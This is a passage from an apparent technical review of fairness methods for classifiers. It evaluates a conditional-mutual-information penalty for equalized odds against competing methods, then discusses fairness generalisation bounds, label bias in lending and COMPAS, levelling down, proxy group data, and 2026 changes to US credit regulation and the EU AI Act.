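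The two figures in a cell can also come from different models. Adversarial training reached its accuracy of 0.725 with a penalty weight of 100, but its AUROC of 0.599 with a weight of about 3. The CMI penalty's two figures for Adult come from the same model.

Adult is a poor test of the CMI penalty, because leaving out gender (Z) already removes most of the violation. An ordinary network trained without Z had a gap of only 0.012, an accuracy of 0.713 and an AUROC of 0.793. With the gap limited to 0.02, the best model with the CMI penalty had a larger gap (0.015), lower accuracy (0.696) and practically the same AUROC (0.794). Models with the penalty matched the ordinary network's accuracy only at a gap of 0.049.

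On Adult, the reduction method's results for randomly drawn decisions match the ordinary network's to every reported digit. The method's constraint may have had no effect, or the evaluation may have used an unconstrained network's scores.

The penalty has its clearest advantage on CelebA. With the gap limited to 0.02, it reached an accuracy of 0.710 and an AUROC of 0.909, while InfoFair, the only other method to meet the limit, could not rank the photographs at all. With a limit of 0.05, FairDRO performed nearly as well as the penalty, with an accuracy of 0.762 compared with 0.774 and an AUROC of 0.919 compared with 0.920.

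### Decisions with a cut-off

Most banks would use a cut-off to turn scores into decisions. On Adult, none of the hard decisions produced with the CMI penalty had a gap of 0.01 or less. With a limit of 0.02, the penalty's best accuracy was 0.751, the highest of any method, but that model's AUROC was 0.49, about the same as random ranking. The model had a mixing weight of 1, so its training ignored the prediction loss. It could reach 75 per cent accuracy only by predicting a low income for nearly everyone, and predicting a low income for everyone would have been 76 per cent accurate.

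Raising the limit to 0.05 allows useful models on Adult and CelebA. These are the best accuracies:

| | Adult | COMPAS | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMI penalty | 0.791 | 0.502 | 0.835 |
| FairDRO | 0.792 | – | 0.840 |
| Reduction method | 0.789 | – | 0.843 |
| InfoFair | 0.789 | 0.499 | 0.791 |
| FR-Train | 0.784 | 0.558 | 0.808 |
| Adversarial training | 0.746 | 0.500 | 0.806 |
| Dummy attributes | 0.399 | 0.579 | 0.651 |
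| Ordinary network without Z | 0.790 | – | – |

On Adult, the top five results differ by less than their standard deviations, and one of those results comes from the ordinary network. On COMPAS, the CMI penalty does no better than a coin toss. Xu's claim that the penalty nearly eliminates the gap on COMPAS while keeping a high AUROC therefore holds only for randomly drawn decisions.

The strict limits are also too fine for a data set as small as COMPAS. A test fold has about 1,056 people, or roughly 260 for each combination of label and race. A perfectly fair model with error rates of one third would show an average gap of about 0.03 by chance alone. A limit of 0.01 or 0.02 on hard decisions therefore excludes most useful models, fair or not, and favours those that give almost everyone the same decision. Averaging predicted probabilities reduces this noise, so the strict limits are more meaningful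 for randomly drawn decisions.

Xu's method of choosing cut-offs also complicates the comparison. Each cut-off maximises accuracy − λ × gap on the training folds, and Xu also uses λ for the penalty weight. If the two values are also the same, a dummy-attribute model with a weight of 512 gets a cut-off chosen with almost no weight on accuracy, while the CMI penalty's weight never exceeds 1. This would explain an odd result on Adult. The dummy-attribute model with that weight ranked people well, with an AUROC of 0.810 and a gap of 0.009, but its cut-off made most of its decisions wrong, since no dummy-attribute model with a gap of at most 0.01 had an accuracy above 0.290.

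Results on the same data can also differ greatly between papers. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports an accuracy of 83.3 per cent, an AUROC of 0.902 and an equalized-odds gap of 2.3 percentage points on Adult with gender as the protected attribute. A method that adjusts decisions after training had a gap of 2.1 points and an accuracy of 80.3 per cent. No model in Xu's Adult tables has an AUROC above 0.82. Xu's version of Adult has only 16 input columns, which may explain much of the difference, though the two papers may also define the equalized-odds gap differently. A method that does well with a weak model may not keep its advantage with a stronger one.

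### Twenty occupations and nine groups

The occupation task tests whether the methods work beyond yes-or-no labels and two groups. Because a single equalized-odds gap is harder to define here, Xu limits CMI instead. With CMI limited to 0.005 nats, the CMI penalty and FR-Train both had an accuracy of 0.087, with AUROCs of 0.600 and 0.590. InfoFair had an accuracy of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.566. With a limit of 0.01 nats, InfoFair had the highest AUROC, 0.603, but its standard deviation was 0.023, so the order of the leading methods is uncertain.

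The 2,576 people are also an unusual selection. Xu removed everyone with a missing value in any feature, although many survey questions apply only to some people. A second version, which treats missing values as a separate category, has 575,989 people, so the main version keeps fewer than one in 200 of them.

On the large version, FR-Train was a strong competitor, and the CMI penalty remained competitive at high utility and low CMI. These results, which Xu published only as curves, weaken the case that direct counting is better than a discriminator, because FR-Train's instability on the smaller data sets may be partly due to a lack of data. Counting is still simpler because it needs no second network.

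### Choosing the best model on the test data

For each limit, Xu used the average results on the test folds to find the penalty weights that met the limit, then reported the one with the highest accuracy or AUROC. Each method therefore reached the reported trade-offs on these data at some weight, but a bank that had to choose the weight before seeing the test results might not reach the same trade-offs.

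The reported values are also likely to be better than the true ones. Suppose the true gap is 0.012 at each of ten weights, and each measured average has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.004. The chance that at least one weight appears to meet a limit of 0.01 is about 97 per cent, and the lowest measured gap will be about 0.006 on average. The effect is smaller when the errors are correlated, as they are when every model uses the same test folds, but it still favours methods with noisy results and methods tested at more weights.

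A model can meet the limit on average and still break it on some folds. On Adult with a cut-off, the CMI penalty's best model under the 0.05 limit had an average gap of 0.031 and a standard deviation of 0.034. Since gaps cannot be negative, five gaps with that average and standard deviation cannot all be below 0.05, so the model broke the limit on at least one fold.

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) trains a network on 30 per cent of the data, adjusts its decisions on another 35 per cent and tests them on the remaining 35 per cent, repeating this with 50 random seeds. It also reports the best result that could be selected using the test data, but only as an upper bound that no real method could achieve. Xu's tables would be easier to interpret if they included both the result on separate test data and this upper bound.

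### What old benchmarks can support

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found that Adult, COMPAS and German Credit were the most used data sets in fairness research, probably because influential early papers had used them. It advises scepticism towards broad real-world claims based on them. Adult comes from a 1994 survey, and *Retiring Adult* (2021) shows that findings about fairness depend on the cut-off for high income, which is rather extreme in Adult. The paper proposed new prediction tasks based on the ACS, the survey behind Xu's occupation data. *WCLD* (2023) notes that researchers often dispute the validity of COMPAS as a benchmark and that chance variation in small data sets can obscure comparisons between methods.

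More recent evidence suggests that a ranking from five data sets would not be stable. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) combined 44 data sets with different protected attributes to make 136 test cases. They ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on each case with five random seeds, for a total of 5,440 trained models. The fairness methods included adversarial debiasing and group-specific cut-offs but no CMI penalty.

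No method was consistently best, and many interventions changed the scores by 0.01 or less. Simson and colleagues tried to predict each method's effect on equalized odds from the properties of the data. How well the other features predict the protected attribute was one of the most useful properties, although it mattered less for adversarial debiasing. This fits Xu's results on Adult, where a network without gender left little to correct. A bank choosing a method would therefore learn more from testing on its own data than from a published ranking.

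### Why a closed gap can reopen

Even a sound comparison on one sample does not guarantee that a model will be fair to new applicants. A model can overfit in fairness as well as accuracy, closing a gap in the training data while the gap remains in the population.

Separation is especially vulnerable to this problem. A large network can memorise its training set and predict every label correctly. Its output is then the same for everyone with the same label, so the training CMI is zero and the penalty has no effect. The network still makes mistakes on new people, and its training has done nothing to make those mistakes equally common in each group. A demographic parity penalty would still affect the memorised predictions if the groups had different base rates.

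Even without memorisation, a small group's observed approval rate can differ greatly from its true rate by chance. A bank that equalises the observed rates in its training data can therefore leave the groups' true rates several percentage points apart.

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* studies this for two groups and a yes-or-no label. Let n_yz be the number of people with label y in group z, and S_yz the sum of their predicted probabilities. The measured violation of separation is

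L = Σ_y | S_y0/(n_y0 + 2) − S_y1/(n_y1 + 2) |.

The fairness generalisation error is the expected value of L on a new sample minus its expected value on the training data. Adding 2 to each count avoids division by zero but distorts comparisons with small groups. If a model approves everyone, L still shows a gap of 0.16 between a group of 10 and a group of 1,000. Most of this distortion cancels in the subtraction when training and test samples have the same composition.

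A model can have a small generalisation error and still be unfair. For example, a model with a fairness gap of 0.3 on both the training data and new data has a generalisation error of zero.

### Bounds based on information

The first bound for separation uses the mutual information between the training data, S, and the model's parameters, W. In its simplest form, with n people in the training set, it is

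generalisation error ≤ √( 2n × E[1/(n_min + 2)²] × I(W;S) ),

where n_min is the size of the smallest combination of label and group. If training always produced the same model, I(W;S) would be zero and the violation would be the same on average in training and on new data. The more the parameters reveal about the particular people in the sample, the more the model can have adapted to them.

Group sizes strongly affect the bound. If there are 4,000 people, 1,000 in each combination of group and label, and the parameters carry 10 nats of information about them, the bound is 0.28. If the smallest combination has only 100 people, the bound rises to 2.8, which is useless because L cannot exceed 2. The corresponding bound for demographic parity depends only on the sizes of the two groups, so a rare label does not weaken it in the same way.

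The proof has a gap. It uses Hoeffding's lemma to derive a bound on exponential averages of L from a bound on its variance, but the lemma requires a bound on the variable's range, not just its variance. McDiarmid's inequality fills this gap when the number of people in each combination is fixed in advance.

I(W;S) is nearly impossible to estimate for a network with thousands of parameters, so the paper replaces it with something simpler. Imagine 2n people in n pairs. A fair coin decides which member of each pair goes into the training set, and the other goes into the test set. If the model is fairer to the people it was trained on, an observer can learn something about the coin tosses by comparing the violations in the two sets. The bound uses the information that a difference in violations, ΔL, reveals about one of the tosses, R:

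generalisation error ≤ average of √( 2n × E[(1/(a + 2) + 1/(b + 2))²] × I(ΔL;R) ).

Here a and b are the sizes of the smallest combination in the training and test sets, and the average is over possible sets of pairs. For each set of pairs, the information is at most ln 2, because R is a single coin toss. The information is also much easier to estimate, since ΔL is one number. By the data-processing inequality, it cannot exceed the information that the parameters contain about all the tosses.

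With 2,000 people in the training set, 500 in each combination, and 0.02 nats of information, the second bound is 0.04. If the smallest combination has only 50 people in each set, the bound is 0.34. Both formulas depend on the size of the smallest combination, so collecting more data from the majority does little to strengthen the guarantee.

### What the overfitting experiments found

The researchers trained neural networks on the COMPAS and Adult datasets, with gender or race as the protected attribute. For each training-set size n, they drew 21 samples of 2n people and randomly split each into training and test halves 50 times, which gave 1,050 runs per method.

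On COMPAS, ordinary training and all three penalties for demographic parity overfitted in fairness, especially when the training set was small. Some penalties slightly reduced the generalisation error, while others increased it, in some cases to twice that of ordinary training. A penalty can therefore reduce the fairness violation more on the training data than on new data. The second bound stayed above the measured errors and followed them closely, including for two methods that target equalized odds and equal opportunity. None of the methods penalised CMI, and the reported equalized-odds experiments used only COMPAS.

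The bounds worsen when groups are unequal in size, so the researchers also tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. They tested this only for demographic parity. The table gives the gap on new data before and after balancing, with gender as the protected attribute.

| Penalty | COMPAS, 250 people | COMPAS, 2,500 people | Adult, 20,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average predictions | 0.056 → 0.042 | 0.026 → 0.003 | 0.038 → 0.020 |
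| HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence | 0.101 → 0.059 | 0.098 → 0.008 | 0.026 → 0.007 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.128 → 0.106 | 0.136 → 0.126 | 0.026 → 0.007 |

Balancing helped in every case, but it reduced the gap about tenfold in only two. It probably helps more by correcting the low weight that HSIC, like mutual information, gives to a small group than by reducing overfitting. Overfitting should shrink as the training set grows, but without balancing, the gap for HSIC on COMPAS was about 0.10 with both 250 and 2,500 people. For equalized odds, a bank would have to balance the combinations of label and group, which is untested here.

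### Guarantees that training can use

Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, point out that the bounds in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* apply only after training. Their own bounds can be part of the training objective. They consider a probability distribution over models, π, chosen before seeing the data, and another, ρ, chosen afterwards. An earlier result that they generalise says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true gap between groups a and b is at most the measured gap plus

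√( [D(ρ‖π) + ln(4√m_a/δ)] / (2m_a) ) + √( [D(ρ‖π) + ln(4√m_b/δ)] / (2m_b) ).

For equalized odds, m_a and m_b are the numbers of people in each group with a given label. The divergence D(ρ‖π) measures how far training has moved the distribution. If the divergence is 5 nats and each group has 1,000 repayers, the allowance is 0.16 at 95 per cent confidence. The allowance rises to 0.32 if group b has only 100 repayers.

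This formula applies only if the bank draws a model at random from ρ. Bastian and colleagues derive a tighter version and extend the guarantee to deterministic decisions made by a weighted vote of the models. Training can then minimise a combination of the bounds on prediction error and unfairness, so the trained model has a guarantee for both. Their results are for yes-or-no labels and two groups. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) proves a bound for several classes and groups, and this bound also weakens as the smallest group shrinks.

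A bank with enough data can avoid these allowances by testing the finished model on people whose data it did not use to train the model or choose the penalty weight. If the model approves about 80 per cent of repayers, testing 1,000 new repayers from each group measures the gap with a margin of error of about 0.035 at 95 per cent confidence. With only 100 from the smaller group, the margin is 0.08, and testing more people from the larger group barely reduces it.

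## What the constraint misses when recorded labels are biased

Tests on new people can confirm that a model satisfies separation, but only with respect to the recorded labels. Suppose a bank has 500 applicants in each of two groups, and half of each group would repay. The bank records every repayer in group a correctly but only 70 per cent of those in group b, so it records the other 75 as defaulters. Let Y* be the true outcome and Y, as before, the recorded one. A model that reproduces Y perfectly has a CMI of zero, because its output never varies among people with the same recorded label. But its true positive rates measured against Y* are 100 per cent for group a and 70 per cent for group b, and I(U;Z|Y*) is 0.059 nats, more than three times the second bank's 0.017.

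A model that predicts Y* perfectly would violate the constraint. It approves the 75 repayers in group b whom the bank recorded as defaulters, so its measured false positive rate is 23 per cent in group b and 0 in the other group, and its measured CMI is 0.047 nats. A penalty on CMI would therefore push training away from the correct model and towards the biased one.

A model can reproduce the biased labels only if the features predict which repayers the bank misrecords, for example because they all live in one district. Suppose instead that the 75 misrecorded repayers are a random selection, and that a model approves 80 per cent of real repayers and 20 per cent of real defaulters in both groups. The recorded repayers are then a representative sample of the real ones, so the measured true positive rates are correct. But the 325 recorded defaulters in group b include 50 real defaulters and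 60 real repayers whom the model approves, which gives a false positive rate of 34 per cent instead of 20. To equalise the measured rates without refusing more repayers, the bank could approve only 5 of the 250 real defaulters in group b. Random errors therefore distort equalized odds but not equal opportunity.

### Arrests as a stand-in for crimes

In the dispute over COMPAS, both sides used rearrest as the label, because nobody observes reoffending directly. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black Americans more than twice as often for drug offences.

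They asked how the COMPAS error rates would change if both races reoffended equally often and the difference in rearrest rates, about 12 percentage points, came from white reoffenders whom the police did not catch. Take 1,000 white defendants. Police rearrested about 390, of whom COMPAS had classified 187 as low-risk. Of the other 610, it had classified 140 as high-risk. If 120 of those 610 reoffended without being caught, the error rates depend on how COMPAS had classified them:

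| White defendants | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Using rearrest as the label | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| All 120 classified as high-risk | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| All 120 classified as low-risk | 0.29 | 0.60 |

In the recorded data, Black defendants had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Fogliato and colleagues found that for most ways of dividing the uncaught reoffenders between the two classes, the racial disparities would be larger than the recorded ones. No division would equalise both error rates at that cut-off. This is evidence against dismissing the disparities as a by-product of unequal base rates, as the incompatibility theorems might lead one to do. The calculation assumes that police make no false arrests and catch every Black reoffender, assumptions that Fogliato and colleagues call implausible but use to simplify the presentation.

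One remedy is to choose a less biased label. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) mentions the common practice of predicting arrests for violent offences, which many researchers believe are less prone to bias. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes also varies with the offender's race.

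Biased labels also affect estimates of how much a fairness constraint reduces accuracy. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that a constrained model may become less accurate at predicting rearrest without becoming less accurate at predicting reoffending. Their reasoning is sound, but it does not show that the constrained model predicts reoffending better. They acknowledge that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, so nobody can check this directly. A CMI penalty also conditions on rearrest, so it can preserve the bias in that label.

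### Loans with unknown outcomes

A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If its data include only the applicants it approved, it cannot measure its own error rates. The bank's decision U is the same for everyone in the data, so the CMI is automatically zero.

The bank could fill in the missing labels with predictions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the true positive rate computed from such labels equals the real rate multiplied by

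κ = P(Y*=1) / P(Y=1),

with both probabilities taken within one group. The bank cannot calculate κ from its own records, because it does not know how many of the people it refused would have repaid. The first bank's groups had 480 and 240 real repayers, of whom it approved 432 and 168. Suppose its predictions identify a third of the refused repayers in each group and classify every refused defaulter correctly. The bank would then count 448 and 192 repayers, so κ is 1.07 and 1.25. The real true positive rates of 0.90 and 0.70 become 0.96 and 0.875, and the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.09. In this example, the multiplier is larger for the group whose good applicants the bank refuses more often, which hides much of the disparity.

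A more reliable remedy is for the bank to lend to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, and to weight their outcomes to represent the rest. This costs money, since many of these borrowers will default.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of label bias by adding it to training data. They changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, trained models without a fairness penalty, and tested them on unaltered data. The table shows some of the gaps in true positive rates. The last column gives the AUROC of a model that predicts the group from the other features.

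| Data and protected attribute | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed | AUROC for group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Employment survey, ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Label bias was most harmful when other features revealed group membership. A model can then learn that positive labels are rarer in one group and lower only that group's scores. If the features reveal little about group membership, the model tends to lower everyone's scores, which is less accurate but affects the groups more equally.

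Leaving much of the disadvantaged group out of the training data had little effect in most tests. When 20 per cent of the group's positive labels were wrong, leaving the group out altogether gave a smaller average gap in six of eight tests. However, all but one of these differences were smaller than their standard deviations. So collecting more data on a disadvantaged group may not help if the labels are biased.

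A bank can correct for random errors if it knows what share of real repayers it records correctly in each group. In the opening example, the bank recorded 175 repayers in group b, which was 70 per cent of the real number. It can infer that there were 250 real repayers, and that it wrongly recorded 75 of them as defaulters. The model with random errors approves 80 per cent of those 75, or 60 people. Subtracting these 60 from the approvals among recorded defaulters leaves 50 approvals among the 250 real defaulters, which gives the correct rate of 20 per cent. If the bank wrongly believed that it recorded 80 per cent of repayers correctly, it would calculate a rate of 27 per cent.

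*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) takes a more general approach. It uses a Bayesian network, a model of which variables influence which, to describe how the true labels became biased, and trains a predictor for the unbiased label. Any such correction depends on information about the errors in the labels. The bank might get this information by re-examining a sample of files.

### Different risks produce different error rates

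Even with perfect labels, unequal error rates may not indicate unequal treatment. Suppose everyone has either an 80 or a 20 per cent chance of repaying, and the bank knows which. In group a, 60 per cent of people have the higher chance, compared with 30 per cent in group b. If the bank approves everyone with the higher chance and no one else, it treats people with the same risk the same way. Yet it approves 86 per cent of repayers in group a and 63 per cent in group b.

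Error rates average over everyone on one side of the cut-off, whereas discrimination concerns whether people near the cut-off face the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, in the expanded version by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), gives a medical example. If doctors screen everyone with at least a 1.5 per cent risk of diabetes, the false positive rate is 79 per cent for Asian Americans and 67 per cent for white Americans. Equalising the rates would mean screening some people at low risk or missing some at higher risk. The paper also proves that for almost every set of group risk distributions, no policy that maximises utility has equal false positive rates.

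Corbett-Davies and Goel used the COMPAS data to consider a rule that detains anyone with at least a 25 per cent risk of rearrest for a violent offence. The best way to equalise false positive rates would be to use cut-offs of 17 per cent for white defendants and 31 per cent for Black defendants. (One sentence in the paper reverses these figures, but its argument requires this order.) A court using these cut-offs would detain some white defendants whose risk is below 25 per cent and release some Black defendants whose risk is above that. Much of the harm from any new crimes by those released would fall on their own communities.

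Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds encourages institutions to collect better information about the group they predict worst. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a higher false positive rate need not result from worse information. In the COMPAS data, their model's AUROC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, although Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. When they degraded the scores for Black defendants until the AUROC for that group was 0.57, barely better than guessing, the two groups' false positive rates became equal.

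The objection is strongest where the labels are reliable and all mistakes are about equally harmful, as may be true of diabetes screening. It is weaker where the labels are arrests, because bias in the labels also distorts the estimated risks. A common cut-off does not guarantee fairness either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood and so refuses creditworthy people in poorer areas, even though its scores are calibrated. Comparing true positive rates could reveal this problem. Unequal error rates are therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but they do not prove discrimination.

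### Levelling down

CMI is zero whether a bank approves 90 per cent or 50 per cent of repayers in both groups. A bank can therefore satisfy the constraint by treating the better-served group worse, which critics call levelling down. The first bank did this when it adjusted its decisions after training, mainly by refusing more of the creditworthy people in group a.

*Beyond Blackwell* (2026) compares two data sources with the same total noise, distributed differently between groups. In the extreme case, where the noise affects only one group and leaves its data uninformative about outcomes, the only rules that satisfy equalized odds ignore the data entirely. Any rule has a true positive rate equal to its false positive rate in that group, so equalized odds requires an equally useless rule for the other group, however good its data are.

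*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) proposes minimum rate constraints instead, which set a floor for every group, so lowering one group's rate never helps to satisfy the constraint. Suppose the first bank must approve at least 80 per cent of repayers in each group. Group a already meets the minimum. In group b, the bank could approve a random third of the applicants it had refused, which adds 24 repayers and about 43 defaulters. Nobody loses a loan, and accuracy falls from 81.2 to 79.3 per cent, compared with 72.8 per cent under equalized odds.

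This also raises group b's false positive rate from 0.20 to 0.47, and default can harm borrowers as well as the bank. The true positive rates still differ by 0.10, so a minimum will not satisfy someone who objects to the inequality itself. But someone mainly concerned about creditworthy people in the worse-served group has good reason to prefer it.

### Causes and combinations of attributes

Separation depends only on the joint distribution of U, Y and Z, so it cannot show why a disparity exists. Hardt and colleagues describe two scenarios that have the same joint distribution but different causes, one in which a score relies on a proxy for the group and one in which it relies on wealth.

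Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tried to estimate the effect of race on COMPAS scores. They reweighted defendants so that the racial groups had similar characteristics, matched similar defendants, and used a causal forest, which combines many decision trees to estimate the effect of one variable. Black defendants had risk scores 12 to 19 per cent higher than other defendants with similar recorded characteristics. These estimates are causal only if the researchers accounted for every relevant difference. The estimates could also be too low because the researchers adjusted for criminal history, which may reflect biased policing.

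Causal methods are harder to use as constraints. Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied path-specific fairness, which limits the causal paths through which race may affect a decision. In their college admissions example, it can require a college to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of test scores. Causal analysis therefore seems more useful for finding the source of a disparity than for constraining a model.

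A bank that applies the constraint to each protected attribute separately can also miss disparities between combinations of attributes. Suppose it approves 90 per cent of repayers among young women and older men, but only 50 per cent among older women and young men. If the four groups are equally large, it approves 70 per cent of repayers of each sex and in each age group. Among repayers, the mutual information between approval and either attribute alone is therefore zero, but between approval and the two attributes combined it is 0.102 nats.

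The remedy is to let Z be the combination of attributes. By the chain rule,

I(U;(Z1,Z2)|Y) = I(U;Z1|Y) + I(U;Z2|Y,Z1),

so if the joint CMI is zero, the CMI for each attribute is too. However, five yes-or-no attributes already give 32 groups, some of them probably small, and CMI gives little weight to rare groups.

### When group data are missing

Measuring or reducing CMI requires information about Z. A penalty uses it only during training, while group-specific cut-offs also use it for every decision.

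Banks that lack this information often guess the group from names or addresses. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, warns that results based on inferred attributes can differ from those based on the true ones. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that independence from even the best guess does not imply independence from the true attribute. Suppose repayers have four equally common profiles, whose members belong to group a with probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The best guess is group a for the first two profiles and group b for the other two. If the bank approves only the first and third profiles, it approves half of each guessed group, but 65 per cent of the repayers who really belong to group a and 35 per cent of those who belong to group b.

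Guesses work better if their errors are unrelated to the decision among people with the same label and true group. Then, if 85 per cent of the guesses for each group are right, a real gap of 0.20 appears as 0.14, and a measured gap of zero means the real gap is also zero. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) reviews earlier work showing that, under similar independence assumptions, adjusting decisions with guessed groups reduces the real equalized-odds violation. It also describes upper bounds on the real violation, which an auditor can compute from the error rate of the guesses.

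Sometimes a bank can find group data only in a separate data set, such as a census. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) finds every joint distribution consistent with both data sets, which gives a range for the fairness measure. If the range is wide, the bank needs data linking the two.

### What the law allows

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long prohibited most lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex, except for purposes such as monitoring mortgage lending. The Act itself prohibits lenders from applying a stricter cut-off to an applicant because of race. The law is less clear on whether lenders may use race only to train a model, without giving the model an applicant's race when it makes decisions.

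On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B. Under that doctrine, a neutral policy could be illegal because of its unjustified effects on a protected group. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the rule takes effect on July 21, 2026, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's interpretation. The change gives lenders less legal reason to measure differences in error rates.

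The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which serve disadvantaged groups. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that this practically eliminates such programmes at those lenders.

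European Union law treats some protected attributes, including ethnic origin, religion and health, as special categories of personal data and restricts their use. Sex and age are not among them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added Article 4a to the AI Act, replacing an earlier provision for high-risk systems. The article allows developers of these systems, including those used for credit scoring, to process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

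Under Article 4a, a developer must

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective
- limit reuse and protect the data, for example by pseudonymisation
- control and document who has access
- keep the data from other parties
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends
- record why the processing was necessary

The article extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias. These conditions suit a CMI penalty, which needs Z only for training and testing. They are harder to reconcile with group-specific cut-offs, because the bank would have to keep using each applicant's ethnic origin after correcting the model.
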